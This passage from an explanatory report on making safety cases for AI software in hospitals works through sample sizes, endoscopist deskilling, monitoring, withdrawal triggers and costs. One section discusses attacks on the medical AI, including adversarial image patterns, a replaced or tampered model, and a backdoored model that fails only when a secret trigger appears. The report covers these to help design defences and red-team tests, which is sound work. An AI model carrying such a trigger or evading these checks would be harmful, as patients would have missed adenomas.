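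This hospital could collect 3,000 cases in nine months for a failure that can happen in any procedure, such as the software freezing the screen. Collecting enough cases to test for missed advanced adenomas would take much longer. The Polish endoscopists found about 0.063 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, so finding 3,000 would take nearly 48,000 colonoscopies, or 12 years of the hospital's work. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is under 1 in 100 would take 300 advanced adenomas, which the hospital could collect in about 14 months. A single hospital should make this weaker claim or pool its data with others.

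The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one video are closer to one case than to 3,000, because the same lighting or dirty lens affects them all.

The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) announced findings from the project behind the prostate software's safety case. According to *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, pathologists changed their initial diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients after seeing the AI's output, and five of the changes could have affected treatment. These figures alone don't show how many changes were correct. By the same arithmetic as before, even if none of the changes was harmful, a sample of 386 patients would rule out only a rate of harmful changes above about 0.8%.

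Detecting a decline in unaided skill takes a different calculation. For 80% power at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of procedures needed in each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the ADR before the software and p₂ is the unaided ADR afterwards. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in the Polish study, requires about 820 procedures in each period. Detecting a smaller fall, to 25%, requires about 2,650, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

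Both numbers hold only if procedures are independent, but one endoscopist's results tend to resemble each other. A common correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of procedures per endoscopist and ρ measures that resemblance. With illustrative values of 40 procedures per endoscopist and a ρ of 0.02, a sample of 820 becomes about 1,460. Comparing the same endoscopists before and after cancels out stable differences between them. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some endoscopists may lose more skill than others.

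A study that detects no drop in unaided ADR hasn't shown that none occurred. For the hospital to claim a drop of no more than three percentage points, the whole confidence interval for the change must lie above that limit. If skill hasn't changed, the hospital would need about 3,550 procedures per period for an 80% chance of showing this, before any correction for clustering. Few hospitals could perform that many unaided procedures alone without switching the software off for much of the year.

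### Why an attack needs different evidence

None of these samples can set a limit on the risk from a deliberate attack, because the attacker chooses the case. Suppose that one image in ten million contains a pattern that makes the software fail. A random sample of 3,000 images has about a 0.03% chance of including one, so the software would almost certainly pass. An attacker who knows the pattern can use it every time.

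Red-teaming, in which testers attack the system with the hospital's permission, doesn't solve this statistical problem. If testers fail in all 20 attempts, 3/n gives an upper bound of 15%, but that number is meaningless because their attempts aren't a random sample of what future attackers will do. A red team's report is useful when it states what access the testers had, how long they spent and what they tried. The hospital can then make a narrower claim that has evidence behind it, for example that someone with a stolen staff password couldn't replace the model in two weeks of trying.

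Mathematical proofs have a similar limit. They can show that changing a particular image by less than a certain amount will not alter the software's answer, but they would not cover a larger change, a different image or a replacement model. Hawkins and colleagues note in the AMLAS guidance that such a result for one image is of little practical use.

The hospital can get better evidence from how it sets up the system. It can send the original video straight to the screen, so an attacker who controls the software can add or remove boxes but can't hide the bowel wall. It can limit who may install updates and check that each one carries the supplier's digital signature. It can also block the software from contacting outside systems except when an update is due. Testers should try to get around each control on a separate copy of the system.

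Some attacks will still succeed, so the hospital also has to estimate how much harm one could do before staff notice it. Every morning, the software could analyse the same stored videos, and a separate program could compare the boxes it draws with the expected ones. This would catch many altered models and faulty updates, but not a model that gives wrong results only when a video contains a secret trigger.

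Suppose the planted-error test shows that endoscopists using blinded software find adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred than they would unaided. The hospital examines about 16 patients each working day. If staff discover the attack within five days, about 80 patients are affected, and endoscopists miss adenomas they would have found unaided in about five of them. If discovery takes three months, the same happens in about 60 of 1,000 patients. This estimate doesn't depend on how likely an attack is, and it shows how many of these misses the hospital would prevent by discovering the attack sooner. It assumes that blinding the software is the worst an attacker can do, which the red team should try to disprove.

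### Ways to keep skill

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) says there is little empirical evidence so far that AI will cause widespread deskilling. That is a reason to start with inexpensive measures that also produce evidence. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are already adopting safeguards for doctors' skills.

The most direct way to measure unaided performance is to have clinicians regularly work without AI. If the hospital switched off the software for a fifth of colonoscopies, it would have 800 unaided procedures a year to study. That is nearly enough to detect a six-point fall in the adenoma detection rate (ADR), before allowing for clustering, but detecting a fall to 25% would take more than three years.

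If the software raises the ADR by 8.1 points, then each year about 65 of those 800 patients would go home with an adenoma that it would have helped to find. Most of these adenomas would be tiny, and if the software doesn't help in this hospital, none would be missed for lack of it. A fifth is therefore a reasonable amount for measuring skill, but nobody has shown that it is enough to preserve it. Endoscopists in both Poland and Japan had regular days without the software, and unaided detection fell only in Poland.

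Clinicians can record their judgement before they see the AI's, as pathologists did in the prostate study, so the hospital does not have to withhold the tool from anyone. Staff can then compare each first judgement with the final diagnosis, which gives the hospital a continuous measure of unaided performance. The main weakness is that a pathologist who knows she will see the AI's answer may put less effort into her own. Her first judgements would then understate her ability, and she might get less practice than the hospital intends.

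This is harder in colonoscopy, where the polyp may be out of view before the endoscopist has recorded anything. The software could delay each box for a second or two to give her a chance to spot the polyp first, but show it immediately if the polyp was about to leave the picture. This might keep her searching actively, but a late box could be easier to miss, so the hospital would have to test the delay on recorded video before using it with patients.

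Training can set a standard for unaided work. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) publishes curricula for endoscopists, and a hospital could use one to decide what trainees must be able to do before they rely on CADe. A curriculum is most useful against never-skilling. It does less for experienced endoscopists, who may meet the standard now and fall below it three years later, so the hospital would have to reassess them.

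Learning about AI doesn't replace practising the skill itself. In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, the British Society of Echocardiography's position statement on AI in heart ultrasound, Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) recommend education in data literacy, interpreting models and quality assurance to counter deskilling. This could help staff recognise when a tool is unreliable, although the 20-hour AI course in Qazi's first trial didn't fully protect doctors from wrong advice. Someone who understands how a model works may also still be unable to measure a heart without it.

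A sensible programme for this hospital would combine a few unaided sessions with planted-error video tests twice a year. The unaided sessions show how the department is doing, while the video tests can reveal a problem with one endoscopist much sooner than her ADR could.

### When to retrain, restrict or withdraw

A tool that passes its tests at launch may become unsafe later, because the supplier may update the model, the hospital may buy new cameras, or endoscopists may change how they search. The physician Ashish Atreja, who runs a generative AI company, says in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that most organisations have no way to monitor their models continuously. His company may benefit from that concern, but the evidence on hospitals' use of the Epic Sepsis Model suggests he is right to worry.

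The hospital should agree on its responses before anyone has to defend a particular result. The limits below are examples, and each hospital would have to choose its own.

| What the hospital sees | Response |
|---|---|
| One endoscopist catches far fewer planted misses than before | Review her recordings, then retrain her and give her more unaided sessions |
| The department's unaided ADR is three points below its starting level | Investigate the patient mix and inspection times, and increase unaided work |
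| The software misses many polyps with one type of camera | Stop using it with that camera |
| The supplier changes the model | Repeat silent running before showing the new version's boxes |
| Someone has altered the software, or the original video fails to reach the screen | Switch it off immediately and investigate |
| A planned review finds no benefit over the rate before installation | Withdraw it |

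Chance alone will set off some of these responses. If the hospital checks ten endoscopists every three months with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect about two false alarms a year even if nobody's skill has changed. The hospital should therefore first look more closely at a poor result. An endoscopist who expects punishment might start choosing easier patients for her unaided sessions, which would distort the measurement.

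An unauthorised change to the software needs a faster response, because waiting for statistical significance would expose more patients. Switching off CADe still leaves patients with an ordinary colonoscopy. A hospital would need spare staff before it could so readily switch off a tool that staff can't easily work without, such as software that has replaced a second reader.

### What it costs and who should pay

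Much of the cost is staff time. If silent running on 1,000 procedures produces two unresolved marks in each, and two experts each spend a minute on every mark, the review takes about 67 hours of expert time. Testing ten endoscopists with planted errors twice a year, for two hours each time, takes another 40 hours. These figures are invented but plausible, and they leave out the red team, the data analyst and the independent reviewers.

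The paperwork can also be substantial. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's pedestrian-braking system and notes that the method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates that could reduce the work. However, templates also make it easier to complete a safety case without thinking about the local risks.

The tool can also create more work. If CADe raised the share of patients who need an early repeat colonoscopy by 3.2 percentage points, as in the Taiwanese trial, this hospital would have about 128 more such patients for each year of use. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Michael Pfeffer, Stanford Health Care's chief information officer, advises hospitals to calculate the extra work before they introduce a tool.

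It would be fair for each party to pay to reduce the risks it controls. The supplier should pay to test the model, fix its security flaws and provide the logs that silent running requires, because it profits from every sale and only it can change the software. The hospital should pay for drills and for maintaining its endoscopists' skills, because it decides how they work. The supplier will pass some of its costs on in the price, but the hospital can then see the cost of safety before it buys.

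Small hospitals could share the fixed costs of testing. A health system or professional society could maintain one library of test videos, run one red team for each product and pool the unaided results. Each hospital would still have to do its own silent running and drills, since its cameras, network and staff differ from those of other hospitals. A hospital that can't afford even those has little basis for claiming that the tool is safe there, and would do better to wait or to use the tool only in a supervised trial.
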